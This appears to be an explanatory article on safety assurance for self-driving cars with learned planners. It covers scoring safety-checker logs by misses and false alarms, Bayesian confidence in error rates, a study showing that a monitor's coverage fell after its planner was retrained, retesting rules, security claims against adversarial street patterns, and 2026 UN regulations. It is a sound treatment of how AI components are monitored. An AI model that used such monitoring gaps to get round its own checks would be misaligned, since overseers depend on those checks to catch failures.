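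If the checker allowed the trajectory and nothing intervened later, the analyst can observe whether a collision followed. After an intervention such as braking, the analyst cannot observe whether the car would have crashed without it, and has to reconstruct that outcome from the data recorded before the intervention. Schwall and colleagues did this for self-driving cars on public roads, and also modelled how other road users might have reacted.

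The entries below come from an invented log in the paper.

| Speed | Distance to object | Closing speed | Checker's decision | Correct decision | How the analyst knows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstruction | Correct |
| 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Intervene | Allow | Reconstruction | False alarm |
| 14.6 m/s | 21.6 m | 7.1 m/s | Allow | Allow | Later events | Correct |
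| 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allow | Intervene | Later events | Miss |

Reconstruction involves choices that can change the score. Suppose the example car's checker rejects a trajectory that holds speed behind the braking van. The car would crash if it followed that trajectory for the full 4 seconds, but the planner would have produced a new one after 0.1 seconds, and that one might have braked. The rule has to specify which of these outcomes counts. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive, but their statistics don't account for this uncertainty. Scoring doubtful cases both ways and reporting both results is a sensible precaution.

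The example log contains 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. At ten decisions a second, that is only 83 minutes of driving, and nearly all of those decisions were probably easy. If only 100 of them called for an intervention, the checker missed 2% of those, although its error rate across all decisions was 0.008%. Decisions made 0.1 seconds apart are also very similar, so the two misses might be a single event.

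### Why the log must separate misses from false alarms

A log that records only "four errors" does not indicate how many of them were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even a claim about the total error rate can be too optimistic.

They use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete description of the assessor's beliefs about every possible error rate, which is hard to justify. The conservative version asks for only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the checker meets its target. It then considers every complete description compatible with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them gives after the new data:

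confidence = aG / (aG + (1 − a)B)

Here a is the initial confidence that the checker meets its target. G is the lowest probability of the observed log among checkers that meet the target, and B is the highest among checkers too unreliable for the claim.

To apply this to the 50,000 decisions, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the checker errs at most once in 10,000 decisions. The assessor is also certain that it errs at least once in 20,000, because no checker is perfect. The claim is that it errs at most once in 5,000. If the log records only four errors of unknown kind, G is about seven times B, and the confidence in the claim is

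0.9 × 7.1 / (0.9 × 7.1 + 0.1) ≈ 98%.

Now the assessor learns that there were two false alarms and two misses. The stated beliefs allow for a checker that meets its target and makes only misses. Such a checker could not have produced the two false alarms, so G is zero and the confidence falls to zero. Further error-free driving cannot raise it. The same driving record and beliefs therefore give either 98% or zero confidence in the claim, depending on how much detail the log contains.

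Zero is an extreme answer, and few assessors would believe that a checker can never raise a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad argue only that the evidence offered so far does not rule out such a checker, whereas evidence about each kind of error does. If earlier tests justify the belief that false alarms and misses each occur at least once in 40,000 decisions, the detailed log again supports the claim with about 98% confidence.

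The difference remains large even with much weaker evidence of this kind. In one of the paper's calculations, a checker makes about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions without an error and then makes an error. If the log identifies the kind of error, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10¹³ more error-free decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the analysis leaves out that detail. Where old logs lack the detail, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible split of the errors by kind and use the lowest result.

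These calculations treat decisions as independent. Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor doubts this, confidence grows at first with the number of error-free decisions but eventually falls, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions were easy.

### A better planner and a less safe car

A log is also evidence only about the software that produced it. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, SAFECOMP 2022) tested how an unchanged safety monitor performs after the network it supervises receives further training.

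The researchers saved five successive versions of an end-to-end network while it learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. A monitor, using a laser scanner and conventional software, braked if an obstacle was too close for the car's speed. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. In each scenario, the network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor and let it brake during the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

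The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had trained longest.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

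With twice as many vehicles, the newer network crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and assumed that it still held for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

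Terrosi and colleagues claim only that this effect can happen, not that it is common. Their car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from one course of training. The monitor still made every version safer. Because the study used replay, the monitor could not cause a crash by braking needlessly, as a real one might. Even so, the result is enough to rule out a safety argument that treats a monitor's coverage as a fixed property of the monitor.

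### Retesting after an update

The study's arithmetic gives a simple test for an update. Let r be the planner's crash rate without the checker and c the coverage of checker and fallback together, so that the car crashes at the rate r(1 − c). An update that changes these to r′ and c′ makes the car safer only if r′(1 − c′) is smaller than r(1 − c), which means

c′ > 1 − (r / r′)(1 − c)

In the scenarios with twice the vehicles, coverage needed to stay above 66% but fell to 60%. If an update halves the example planner's crash rate and coverage was 90% before, it makes the car safer only if coverage stays above 80%.

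Showing this requires failures made by the new planner. By the same reasoning as in the attack tests, 14 independent failures, all caught, would show with 95% confidence that coverage exceeds 80%. If the checker misses one, the engineer needs 22 failures in total. Better planners fail less often, so the engineer has to search longer for failures to test. Replaying the old planner's failures helps find abilities that retraining has lost, but it cannot replace testing on the new planner's failures.

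A workable rule for the example car is therefore:

- After any change to the planner, run the new version alone through all the scenarios and collect its failures.
- Repeat those scenarios with the checker and fallback switched on, and measure new false alarms in harmless traffic.
- Release the update only if the complete car is at least as safe as before, however much the planner has improved.
- Start a new log of scored decisions.

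Changes to the checker, the fallback, the sensors or an alarm threshold call for the same tests. Discarding all the older evidence may be too strict, because statistical methods can carry some of it across a change when there is good reason to expect an improvement. Given the SAFECOMP result, there must be good reason to expect that improvement in the car as a whole.

### Why security needs a different claim

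BMW estimates risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs by how often the car fails in it. Blocked lanes will probably be about as common next month as they are now, but attacks have no such stable rate. A fleet might drive 10 million hours without encountering a hostile pattern, then encounter hundreds in a week because someone has published one that works. The earlier driving would have been a poor basis for estimating that week's risk.

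The other factor in the multiplication is also invalid, because Salako and Muhammad's statistics assume a stable mix of driving conditions, but an attacker chooses the conditions.

A security claim should therefore state what an attacker with a given kind of access cannot achieve, not how often attacks will occur. For the example car, the claim could be that a person who can alter objects on the street, but cannot reach the car's network or deceive its radar and laser scanner, cannot make the car hit a vehicle that those sensors detect. This claim rests on the separation of the checker's inputs from the cameras, the barriers that protect the network, and tests by attackers who know the design. Because new attacks will appear, the claim also needs a review date and evidence that the company can notice an attack and update the fleet quickly. The retesting rule applies to each security update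 because the update changes the car.

### Standards and regulations in late 2026

Regulators have moved towards asking for this kind of argument instead of a fixed driving test. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must maintain audited safety processes throughout the system's life, test the system credibly and supply structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report its performance in service and store driving data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists simulation, track tests and road tests as the required forms of validation.

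| Document | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for AI components, including their data and development tools | Published in 2024, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | A structured safety case whose evidence others can examine | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles | Published, voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity and a system for managing it | In force |
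| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, audited processes, credible tests and monitoring in service | Voted through, not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same requirements, for countries under a separate agreement | Adopted, takes effect through national law |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, although news reports in June described it as adopted. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

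The United States, Canada and China are not part of the agreement behind Regulation 185. The US regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global text, partly to decide how that text might relate to future US rules. China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

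The UN rules leave much to the assessor's judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits learned planners, because a company could train a planner to pass any fixed set of tests. It also means two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) describes draft guidance meant to make assessors' judgements more consistent.

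The voluntary standards do not close this gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the risk limit for the whole car into targets for each AI component. Werling and colleagues object that the existing standards do not explain how to do this for cars without an attentive driver, and they try to provide the missing step with their network of causes. On the security side, the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434. A company that follows the standard therefore has much of the evidence it needs for approval, but a well-run security process does not show that a particular planner resists a printed pattern.

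### A checklist for the assessor

- What rate of harm does the company claim, and for which roads, speeds and weather?
- Wherever the safety case multiplies two failure rates, what measurement shows that the failures are independent?
- How much does the estimated risk rise if rain, speed or another shared cause has a stronger effect than the model assumes?
- Who held the validation data, and could the developers see it?
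- Does the checker's log separate misses from false alarms, and by what rule did analysts reconstruct the outcome after each intervention?
- How many independent events lie behind the number of decisions in the log?
- Did the current version of the planner produce the failures used to measure the checker's coverage?
- Which attackers does the security claim cover, and when does the company have to review it?
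- What finding in service would make the company take the cars off the road, and who has the authority to decide?
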